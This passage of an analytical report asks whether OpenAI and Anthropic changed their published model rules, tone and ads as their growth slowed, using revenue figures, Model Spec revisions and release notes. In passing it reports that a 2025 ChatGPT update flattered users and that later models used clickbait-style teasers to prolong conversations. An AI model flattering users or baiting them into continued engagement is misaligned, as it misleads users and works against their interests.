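News reports also made OpenAI's revenue appear to fall when it hadn't. Outlets put its annualised revenue at $70 billion in September 2026 and $50 billion in October. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher figure counted cloud partners' sales the way Anthropic does, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. Plotting the two figures as one series would show a false drop of 29% in a month.

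### Tighter defaults came before slower growth

In August 2025, after months of very fast growth, OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, the new default model, validated users less than GPT-4o had and pushed back against delusional thinking. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Also in August, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. Concern about harm, or about lawsuits over it, explains the added caution much better than growth does.

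OpenAI also introduced content restrictions in early August, and its executives later linked them to weaker use. Friar, who had first disputed outside estimates of a slowdown, told investors on a private call that time spent had declined slightly after the restrictions took effect. This account comes from TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO acknowledges ChatGPT growth slowdown tied to content restrictions* (2025), which summarizes a report by the journalist Alex Heath, who relied on someone present on the call. According to the summary, OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions for adults from December.

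If Friar was right, tighter defaults first slowed ChatGPT's growth, which reverses the order in the hypothesis. OpenAI then had a specific reason to loosen them, because it thought it knew which change had reduced the time users spent on ChatGPT. A company whose growth slowed for some other reason, such as running out of new customers, might not respond by changing its chatbot's rules.

Her explanation may be incomplete. The Information traces the slowdown to the release of GPT-5, which users criticized as colder than GPT-4o and less of an advance than they had expected. Competition was also growing. Grant found that the share of ChatGPT users who also used Perplexity, a rival app, had doubled since July but was still small. All of this happened within a few months, and outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed.

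### October 2025: "Code Orange"

In mid-October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now relax some of its restrictions. Users would be able to choose a friendlier personality, and from December, age-verified adults could have erotic conversations.

That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI's expectations had fallen far. Weekly users had recently been growing 9% a month, and the company was now making an emergency effort to add 5% to its daily users in under three months.

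This episode fits the slowdown hypothesis better than anything else in OpenAI's record. Turley, an OpenAI executive, wrote that the safer model was failing to win users and set a numerical target in the same month that Altman, the chief executive, promised to relax the rules. But use had slowed while OpenAI's revenue was on its way to more than tripling that year, so the episode supports a version of the hypothesis about users and time spent rather than revenue. Turley also blamed competition, which would have been a reason to act even if ChatGPT had still been growing quickly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't give the day of Turley's announcement, so it is unclear whether it came before or after Altman's post.

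Altman's stated reason had some support. In October, psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that it did much better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. If a company's model has become better at recognizing vulnerable people, the company can reasonably allow everyone else more freedom.

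That argument works less well for emotional attachment. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, which would be about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this, since some of those people would have been ill anyway. But a warmer or erotic chatbot could plausibly deepen attachment. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica affects well-being, but it announced the feature before getting an answer.

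The idea of allowing erotica also predated the slowdown. In 2020, OpenAI's staff argued over Replika, a companion app that then ran on an OpenAI model and whose users often had sexual conversations with their companions. Some thought this was too risky, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do as they wanted. OpenAI stopped working with Replika and banned developers from using its models for adult content in 2021. The argument for allowing erotica therefore didn't originate with weak engagement in 2025, though weak engagement may explain why OpenAI accepted it then.

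OpenAI soon changed the model's tone as well as its rules. In early 2026, its leaders told investors that ChatGPT's growth had picked up again thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to The Information. These updates had a warmer personality and did better at workplace tasks. Executives believed that warmth helps growth, or at least wanted investors to believe it. But because the updates changed both warmth and competence, the effect of each is unclear. OpenAI was also raising money, so it had an obvious reason to say its slump was over.

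### December 2025: "code red"

By December, OpenAI was more worried about Google than about its own restrictions. In a "code red" memo, Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges* lists the memo's priorities as personalization, speed and reliability. Altman also promised a chatbot that could answer a wider range of questions, according to Gizmodo.

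Speed and reliability improve a chatbot without relaxing its restrictions. The other two priorities are ambiguous. Personalization can make a chatbot more useful, but it also makes the chatbot harder for users to leave. Answering a wider range of questions could mean the model knows more or refuses less.

The timing fits well with competition as the explanation. Altman told staff that a new reasoning model, due the following week, beat Google's Gemini 3 in internal tests, Fortune (2025) reported. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 5.6% in December, the second monthly decline in a row, while visits to Gemini's rose by 28%, according to Similarweb data in Fortune (2026). The holidays can't explain why the two sites moved in opposite directions, though people might visit chatbots less at that time of year, and Apptopia had seen ChatGPT's daily users stop growing for a month the previous winter.

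OpenAI played down the alarm. Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, called a "code red" something that many businesses occasionally do to sharpen their focus. Turley said publicly that the company wanted ChatGPT to "continue growing" and to feel "even more intuitive and personal". The public and private accounts both focus on growth and a more personal product.

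OpenAI responded to slower user growth by delaying advertising. This is evidence against the simplest harvesting argument, in which a company with fewer newcomers to attract starts making more money from the users it already has. The delay fits better with Aghion and Stein's model, in which a slowing company first tries harder to grow and turns to profit later. The ease of switching to Gemini may also have played a part, since ads could drive users away. According to Ynetnews, the Journal reported high churn, meaning that many existing users were leaving.

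### Advertising

OpenAI delayed ads only briefly, and began showing them in ChatGPT in February 2026. Landymore (2026) recalls in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that Altman had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort". OpenAI first tested the ads on some users, and they help pay for the free version. In the January post, Friar wrote that ads must be clearly labeled and genuinely useful, and gave a general rule for making money from ChatGPT: "If it does not add value, it does not belong." OpenAI also promised that ads would not influence the model's answers.

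Friar defended the decision at Davos as a way to widen access. She said OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). The user figures also make the decision look commercially sensible. In February 2026 ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million consumer subscribers, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). Roughly 17 out of 18 users had no consumer subscription, and each of their conversations cost the company money.

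OpenAI's spending plans explain its decision to sell ads better than slower growth does. It was already planning ads before the "code red" memo, which delayed them, and its revenue was then growing faster than 200% a year. OpenAI had committed to more than $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, and by February 2026 it was telling investors that it would spend about $600 billion by 2030, as Fortune (2026) reported. Its revenue forecast for 2030 was $280 billion. Reaching that from $20 billion in five years requires growth of about 70% a year, so OpenAI had reason to look for new sources of revenue even while its revenue was growing quickly.

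Slower user growth could still have affected the timing of OpenAI's ads, which would fit the harvesting argument. But no published memo or testimony connects the two, and the company had delayed ads when it was most worried about users.

Ads were still too small a business in August 2026 to test the revenue-model explanation. OpenAI said that month that its advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year. That was about 2.5% of its annualised revenue of $40 billion. Friar also told shareholders that month that business customers now brought in more than consumers, months earlier than forecast, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. That article describes $40 billion as roughly double the figure of a year earlier, while Epoch AI's figure of $13 billion for August 2025 would make it triple. Either way, ads contributed very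 little of the increase.

### Why OpenAI shelved erotica

The adult-content plan missed its December date, then a second one in the first quarter of 2026. In late March, OpenAI postponed it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, describes several simultaneous problems.

Engineers had found it hard to retrain models they had built to avoid sexual content. When they used data that included such content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. The age-estimation system was wrong about one time in ten in internal tests. Letting through even one minor in ten would expose 100,000 of every million children who used ChatGPT. Advisers warned of unhealthy attachments, and one feared that OpenAI would create a "sexy suicide coach". Some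 employees couldn't see how the feature served the company's mission. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for "relatively small upside".

OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. This is a reasonable aim, but those questions were already open when Altman announced the feature in October. Between October and March, the technical failures became clear and OpenAI's legal exposure grew. The company faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, and that week it listed them among its main business risks in a document for investors.

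Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* connects both the proposal to allow erotica in ChatGPT and its withdrawal to money. Altman made the proposal amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, and OpenAI dropped it while preparing to go public. In the same few days, the company closed its video app, Sora, and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT. Gus Hurwitz, a technology-law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that the retreat looked first like "a pure business decision", since a company seeking investors wants to avoid legal and political uncertainty. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, instead cited growing public pressure over children's safety and mental health.

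A defender of the slowdown hypothesis could argue that OpenAI dropped the plan because it no longer needed it. Executives were by then telling investors that user growth had recovered, so OpenAI had less to gain from a controversial feature. If so, the hypothesis would also work in reverse, with faster growth leading to tighter rules.

The revenue figures make that harder to believe. The Journal reported in late April that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026. Only three months of the year had finished by then, so at least one of the misses must have come before the decision in March. Revenue growth was weak that spring, so the hypothesis predicts that OpenAI would be loosening its rules or at least continuing with its plans to loosen them. Instead, the company abandoned its most conspicuous plan to do so and shifted its focus to business customers.

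The investors who objected wanted growth as much as other investors did, but they didn't expect erotica to add much. They might not have objected if they had expected it to double ChatGPT's revenue.

OpenAI could not get the models to produce erotica without also producing illegal material, and this alone could have stopped the launch. The retreat therefore doesn't clearly show that OpenAI put legal caution ahead of growth, because we don't know what its managers would have done with a version that worked. If they had launched erotica in December as planned, while use was weak, people would now cite the launch as the leading example of a slowing company loosening its rules.

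In September 2026 ChatGPT was still refusing erotic requests, and OpenAI had given no new date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI had also tightened the defaults further for younger users. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, from August, describes a version with stronger protections and features to promote healthy use. OpenAI automatically gives this version to anyone who says they are between 13 and 17, or whom its system judges to be under 18. The launch came during the quarter in which revenue grew by nearly 50%, and two months after the state attorneys general had demanded the company's records. OpenAI may have tightened the defaults because growth meant it could afford to, because the investigation made the change urgent, or both.

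### The plateau of late 2026

Forlini, citing the Journal, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at $50 billion in October and November 2026, about 20% below plan. The plan was therefore for a little over $62 billion.

Quarterly results will largely hide the plateau. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion averages out to $40 billion a year, but revenue was growing so fast that its annual rate reached about $50 billion by the end of the quarter. If it then stayed flat through December, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. A researcher who dated slowdowns by quarterly revenue could record strong growth for a period when monthly revenue wasn't growing, and would look for the slowdown's effects too late.

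Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that insiders blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and customers who haven't increased their spending for the flat revenue. GPT-6.2 came out in November, so it can't explain why revenue was already flat in October. Rivals were also gaining. Forlini mentions a well-received new Google model and a GPT-6.2 tester who recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding.

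If this diagnosis is right, changing ChatGPT's personality would do little to help. Businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, and a company that pays for coding work won't buy more of it just because the model is friendlier or more willing to discuss sex. A better coding model or a lower price would help more. In 2025 the problem was that consumers were using ChatGPT less, so changing its tone and restrictions was a natural remedy to try.

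OpenAI told Forlini that its advertising was "scaling rapidly", that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, and that its cybersecurity products were another major focus. Of these, only advertising gives the company more reason to hold consumers' attention, and it could become a much larger part of the business if sales to companies stay flat.

It is too early to tell whether the plateau has affected ChatGPT's defaults, personality or advertising. The news became public on 4 December. Managers will have seen the figures earlier and could have changed a system prompt or the number of ads within days, but changes in training take longer to reach users. OpenAI had largely settled how GPT-6.2 would behave before anyone could know that October and November would be flat. The two-month plateau may also be temporary. Revenue growth also slowed in the spring, then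 rebounded a quarter later.

OpenAI is under more pressure now than it was then. It is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it sought, and its public offering planned for 2027 gives it the motive Stein describes for inflating its current results. But it has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. At that rate its money would last almost three years, so it can afford to wait for a better model if its investors will let it.

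## How have the published rules for model behaviour changed, and when?

Most of OpenAI's growth figures come from leaks, but its rules for its models are public and dated, so anyone can check whether the rules became looser after growth slowed. OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 and had revised it at least six times by August 2026. Some changes loosened the rules and some tightened them. Others tilted the models toward engagement or away from it, and some were neutral.

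### More freedom for users, 2024 to early 2025

The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, outlined in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), had six rules, including one against producing "not safe for work" content. It also listed defaults, including that the model shouldn't try to change anyone's mind. In OpenAI's example, a user keeps insisting that the Earth is flat after the model mentions the scientific consensus. In the approved reply, the model drops the matter because everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI asked for feedback on this default in particular because it could reinforce misinformation.

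The *Model Spec* of 12 February 2025 was a thorough rewrite. OpenAI put "maximizing helpfulness and freedom for our users" first among its general principles, ahead of minimizing harm. It said in its announcement that no idea was inherently off limits for discussion, though instructions for building a bomb still were. OpenAI also intended one chapter, "Stay in bounds", to cover every reason a model could have for refusing a request. If the list were open-ended, a cautious model could always find a reason to refuse.

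Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also notes that OpenAI moved its rules inside the *chain of command*, the ranking that decides whose instructions prevail when they conflict. The 2024 rules had stood above that ranking. After the move, whoever controlled the top level could change the rules below it.

The February version of the Spec loosened the rules more clearly than any other, and OpenAI published it while ChatGPT was growing very quickly. One passage suggests a commercial reason unrelated to a slowdown. OpenAI wrote that it gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". That sentence is about OpenAI's customers, but the company presumably knew that the same applied to ChatGPT. OpenAI also wanted its models to give users more critical feedback, so the changes weren't purely permissive.

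The *Model Spec* of 11 April 2025 kept February's rules on whose instructions take priority. As in February, it prohibited only sexual content involving minors in every context, "to maximize freedom for our users". In it, OpenAI also compared the model to a conscientious employee who shouldn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant". Two weeks later, OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

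In the 2024 draft of the Spec, OpenAI also wrote that it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer erotica in age-appropriate contexts. In the 2025 rewrite, it reported that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode" and said it was exploring how to provide one. This change came months before ChatGPT's usage flattened, which is further evidence that the adult-content plan didn't begin with the slowdown.

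### Stricter rules while usage was flat

OpenAI revised its *Model Spec* on 12 September 2025, just after ChatGPT's number of daily users had stopped growing. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision added limits on what models may do when they act on a user's behalf, and a new section called "No other objectives". The October 2025 *Model Spec* says a model must not pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI". It gives the example of a user on the free plan who is short of money and asks about upgrading. The approved reply says the free plan may be enough for their needs, and the disapproved reply urges them to pay.

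The September rule limits only the goals a model may have in a conversation. OpenAI chose the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 partly because it did well in the A/B test, so the model didn't need a goal of raising daily use. A company could follow the rule fully and still choose models this way.

In March 2026, OpenAI described the same section as a commitment to optimize replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This goes further than the earlier commitment because it covers how OpenAI trains its models as well as what the models try to do. But the October 2025 text of the section doesn't mention time on site, and the release notes for the December revision mention only minor edits beyond the rules for teenagers. Either OpenAI added the promise without drawing attention to it, or its March post described the section as promising more than it does. The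 wording also lets OpenAI decide which time on site counts as "non-beneficial".

OpenAI's revision of 27 October 2025 was the strictest for adults. It extended the rule against encouraging self-harm to cover delusions and mania. If a user says that newscasters can read their thoughts, the model should acknowledge the feeling without confirming the belief. If a user who hasn't slept for two nights wants to fly to Iceland tomorrow to "connect the final dots", the model should suggest that they rest and talk to someone, and should not search for flights.

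A new section of the Spec, "Respect real-world ties", contains its clearest restrictions on behaviour that could increase engagement. OpenAI forbids its models from having any relationship with a user that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human relationships. The models may not start flirting or escalate emotional closeness. When a user feels lonely, the model may offer to talk, but it may not say that the user is special to it or that talking to them makes it happy. OpenAI made this a "root" rule, which no user, developer or system prompt can override.

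OpenAI published these rules in the month of Turley's "Code Orange" over daily users. If the slowdown hypothesis were right, the written rules should have loosened then. OpenAI had probably started work on the rules earlier, since it had been updating how its models handle distress and the Raine family had sued in August. But it did not delay or soften the text, though it could have.

A published rule can reveal little about a plan to loosen it. About two weeks after Altman promised erotica for verified adults by December, the Spec still banned models from writing it and described a grown-up mode as something OpenAI was exploring. The ban was also only a "system" rule, one level below root, so OpenAI could have switched it off for verified adults with a system message, without changing the published text.

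In December 2025, two weeks into the "code red", OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits OpenAI to putting teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals, and to encouraging offline relationships. The models should refuse to engage in sexual or violent immersive roleplay with teenagers or to help them hide dangerous behaviour. The American Psychological Association reviewed a draft. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) linked the new rules to growing pressure on AI companies over how teenagers use chatbots, which fits the legal-exposure explanation.

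These principles also tighten the defaults for some adults, because OpenAI said that ChatGPT would treat people as under 18 whenever their age was uncertain. But they could later make it easier to loosen the defaults for adults, because a company that can reliably tell teenagers from adults has less reason to apply the teenagers' rules to adults.

The August 2026 revision of OpenAI's Spec clarified what relationships between a model and a teenager are appropriate, and how a model should treat a false premise in a question. It also removed guidance that only older models had needed. OpenAI's March 2026 post gives an example of how such guidance becomes unnecessary. The Spec used to tell models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do so in training. This supports the explanation that rules change because models improve.

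| Version | Main change | Coding | Growth at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First draft | Starting point | Fast |
| February 2025 | User freedom first; no idea off limits | Loosening | Fast |
| April 2025 | Priorities among instructions unchanged | Neutral | Fast |
| September 2025 | No revenue goals; limits on acting for users | Tightening | Usage flattening, revenue fast |
| October 2025 | Delusions and mania; real-world ties | Tightening; opposite of engagement tilt | Usage weak, revenue fast |
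| December 2025 | Principles for under-18s | Tightening | User growth slow, revenue fast |
| August 2026 | Relationships with teenagers; false premises | Tightening | User growth slow, revenue rebounding |

If the slowdown is measured by usage, the table shows the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. The rules were loosened only once, during fast growth, and all four revisions after usage flattened tightened them. If the slowdown is measured by revenue, the table hardly tests the hypothesis, because only the August 2026 revision followed the weak sales of early 2026, and revenue was growing quickly again by then. That revision also came too early to reflect the plateau of October and November.

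Classifying a revision as loosening, tightening or neutral involves judgment. Someone could reasonably call the September revision neutral, because most of it concerned new products that act for users. But the revisions after April 2025 are hard to classify as loosening overall.

### Usage policies follow a different schedule

OpenAI banned adult content in 2021, when it had very little revenue, so neither fast nor slow growth explains that tightening well. In January 2024, while growing very quickly, it loosened its policies by removing an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses, though it still forbade customers to develop weapons or harm people with its tools. This widened the range of possible customers but didn't change how ChatGPT talks to anyone.

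A usage policy can forbid something the model does by default. In the April 2025 Spec, OpenAI approves of the model writing a persuasive speech for a political candidate if the speech doesn't target particular people or groups. OpenAI notes in the same section that its usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. A campaign manager could therefore get the speech from ChatGPT but break OpenAI's rules by using it.

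In late October 2025, OpenAI merged several policies into one. The new text barred customers from providing tailored legal or medical advice without involving a licensed professional. Some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions, but OpenAI said the model's behavior hadn't changed. Anyone who coded the policy as a tighter default would therefore have wrongly recorded a change in the model's behavior.

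### Changes of tone in the release notes

OpenAI adjusts ChatGPT's tone much more often than it revises the Spec. It announces some of these adjustments in short release notes, which are closer to what users experience.

The notes left out an important change in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. BGR quotes OpenAI's note for that update, which mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI later admitted its notes hadn't contained enough information and promised to announce even subtle updates. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an OpenAI model designer also said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The note didn't mention that message either.

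Later notes describe tone more openly:

| Date | Change | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o more "proactive" | Engagement tilt, soon withdrawn |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant better at recognizing distress | Tightening |
| 10 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking spends less time on answers by default | Neutral |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational | Weak engagement tilt |
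| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant more measured and grounded | Weak opposite |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o removed from ChatGPT | Opposite of engagement tilt |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant has fewer dead ends and caveats | Loosening; weak engagement tilt |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers | Opposite of engagement tilt |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant more natural, with fewer overlong replies | Neutral |

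Early 2026 is the most informative period, because user growth was slow and OpenAI was missing monthly sales targets. The notes from then don't show managers pushing steadily for engagement. On 22 January, OpenAI used the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant's personality more conversational, which should make people more inclined to keep talking, but nineteen days later it made the same model's tone more measured.

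The most striking change came in March, when OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". The only obvious purpose of these phrases, which resemble clickbait headlines, is to get the user to send another message, so reducing them was a move away from encouraging engagement.

The teasers must have started at some point, but when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant only 13 days earlier, its release note mentioned better conversational flow and not teasers. Companies naturally announce when they fix a model's annoying habit, but not when the habit appears. Release notes therefore make a company look better than its models' full history would, and a count of tilts and corrections based on them will be biased toward corrections.

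The teasers may also have a harmless origin. In the April 2025 Spec, the approved answer to a request for the full text of a copyrighted book was that the model couldn't help. By October, the approved answer ended with an offer to summarize the book "if you like". OpenAI had meanwhile adopted a style of refusal that gives users whatever help is safe, and such an offer is useful. A model that learned from thousands of these examples could start ending every reply with an offer, even if nobody intended to prolong conversations. This is only a guess, because OpenAI hasn't explained where the habit came from.

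The January cut in thinking time is difficult to classify. OpenAI said users preferred faster replies, but faster replies are also cheaper to produce, so a critic could see the cut as the quiet degradation expected under the harvesting argument. OpenAI also mistakenly shortened thinking time in the "extended" setting, which people choose when accuracy matters more than speed, and restored it on 4 February. Since OpenAI announced and corrected the error, it seems unlikely to have intended degradation, at least in that setting.

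OpenAI began writing fuller notes after the April 2025 failure, shortly before usage flattened. The number of recorded tone changes would therefore have risen even if OpenAI had changed ChatGPT no more often than before, so comparing the counts before and after the slowdown would mostly reflect OpenAI's record-keeping.

### Anthropic's constitution and usage policy

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in 2023, a list of principles drawn from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026, it replaced the list with a much longer document that explains the reasons for its rules.

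In the new constitution, Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging, and not to encourage reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake, which resembles OpenAI's rule against revenue goals. The constitution treats needless caution, caveats and lecturing as real drawbacks. In this report's terms, it combines some loosening on refusals with a tilt away from engagement.

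Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast in January 2026, so a slowdown can't explain either half of the change. The same is true of the September 2025 revision to its usage policy. Anthropic had broadly prohibited lobbying and campaign content, but the revised policy prohibited only political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that targeted voters. The revision also tightened the rules on hacking.

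In October 2026, just after a quarter of slower growth, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. It tightens the rules for customers and has little bearing on Claude's defaults. Still, a company anxious to keep every user probably wouldn't add a new reason to exclude even a few.

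Anthropic's documents therefore contain no example of rules being loosened after revenue growth slowed. But the company's growth did not slow until the third quarter of 2026, so there has been little time for that to happen.

### What a written rule can hide

The Model Spec describes the model and leaves out much of the product around it. OpenAI can change what ChatGPT remembers, when it sends notifications or how many ads it shows without editing the Spec. The Spec also doesn't specify how much weight OpenAI gives to users' approval in training, or which version it launches when an A/B test and its own experts disagree. In October 2025, a team could have fully complied with the section "Respect real-world ties" while working toward Turley's 5% target, since nothing in that section forbids, for example, ending a recipe with a teaser.

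A revision to the published rules can also appear before or after the change it describes. OpenAI aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so part of the October 2025 text may have described models that users wouldn't get until January. But OpenAI also says that much of the drafting summarises policies other teams have already settled. GPT-5 Instant's training on signs of distress reached users on 3 October, more than three weeks before the matching rule was published. Matching publication dates to monthly growth figures therefore gives a false sense of precision.

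A change in model behaviour may also not appear in the Spec at all. In early August 2025, OpenAI introduced the content restrictions that Friar later blamed for the fall in time spent on ChatGPT, but the release notes list no revision of the Spec that month.

Strict rules may also be easy to adopt, since a company under public pressure can rewrite its rules without changing its models, as Chan pointed out. Regulators, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers read the Spec, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff help review it. The repeated tightening of the rules from September 2025 is therefore good evidence that legal and public pressure affected what OpenAI wrote, but weaker evidence about how its models behaved.

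### Why the commitments still matter

The rules constrain OpenAI in some ways. It publishes the text of each version, so anyone can compare two versions line by line. To let its models initiate flirting, it would have to delete a sentence, and reporters and state attorneys general could quickly find the deletion. OpenAI itself argues that published rules constrain change by requiring it to be explicit. A comment under *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* similarly argues that if OpenAI officially confirmed its promises, they would be harder to break and easier to press other companies to adopt.

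Written rules also settle arguments about what a company intended. ChatGPT began flattering people in April 2025, even though OpenAI's Spec told models not to be sycophants. The rule didn't prevent the failure, but it probably made it harder to defend, because OpenAI couldn't plausibly call the flattery a matter of taste. Without a published rule, OpenAI could have described the new personality as friendlier and waited for the complaints to die down.

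Some of the rules could also cost OpenAI money. "Respect real-world ties" is a root rule, so it binds every developer who builds on OpenAI's models, including those who want to sell a jealous or possessive companion. OpenAI could have made it a default that developers can switch off, as it did with many other rules. It chose the stricter form in a month when its executives were alarmed about usage, so the choice is harder to dismiss as public relations than a general statement about well-being would be.

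American consumer-protection law also forbids companies to deceive their customers. If OpenAI trained its models to increase time on site after promising not to, the promise could become evidence against it. How much this deters OpenAI depends on whether outsiders could detect such training. The evidence would be in its training records and its models' behavior, not in the text of the Spec.

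## Do AI companies with other sources of revenue behave differently?

OpenAI sells subscriptions, business software and, since February 2026, advertising, so its record makes it hard to separate the effect of slower growth from the effect of its revenue sources. Other AI companies rely much more on one kind of customer. If the revenue model matters most, models from companies that sell advertising or companionship should encourage people to keep using them even while revenue grows quickly, and models from companies that sell tools for work to businesses should not, even when growth slows.

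### Anthropic has slowed before

Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging customers for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Subscriptions bring in a smaller share. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's revenue at $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Together, the two articles give Anthropic's revenue for every quarter since early 2025, though some quarterly figures have to be calculated by subtraction.

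| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% |
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| October to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.95 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, in both dollar and percentage terms. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes this to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52%.

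But Anthropic's growth had slowed before. Its growth rate fell by more than half during 2025 and then rebounded, and Mowshowitz expected another rebound in the last quarter of 2026. The prospectus, however, cautioned investors not to expect growth at comparable rates.

The 2025 slowdown is therefore a second test of the hypothesis. In January 2026, just after the weakest quarter of that year, Anthropic published its new constitution, which discourages both needless refusals and engagement for its own sake. The slowdown hypothesis predicts the guidance on refusals but not the guidance on engagement. Even the guidance on refusals is weak evidence, because Anthropic had already used a version of the text to train Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

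### No ads, but a meter

In February 2026, days before ads appeared in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised to keep them out of Claude. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into the possible causes, while one with ads would also have to consider whether it could sell something. Even ads kept separate from the replies would give the company a reason to maximize how long users stay and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one.

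This is the revenue-model explanation in Anthropic's own words, but the company gave up little by making the promise. It had never sold an ad, and it used the promise to attract customers, running Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots with ads. It also left room to change course, saying it would be open about its reasons if it ever needed to revisit the decision. Anthropic did keep the promise through the slow quarter, since Rijo found no advertising plan in the October filing.

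A company without ads can still profit from longer conversations. When customers pay by the token, doubling the length of a reply doubles the revenue from the model's output. Businesses can see this on their bills and compare prices, which limits how much a supplier can lengthen replies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had too little computing power of its own and bought more on expensive short-term contracts, which Nolan describes as the main reason it returned to an operating loss. Longer conversations with flat-fee subscribers would have added to that cost without bringing in more revenue.

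### What Anthropic did after the slow quarter

Anthropic relaxed some of its rules for customers after its growth slowed. It announced a new usage policy on 8 October 2026, eight days after the quarter ended, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, identifies two rules that it loosened. Political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude to target voters with personalized messages, and journalism is no longer on the list of high-risk uses, which carry extra requirements.

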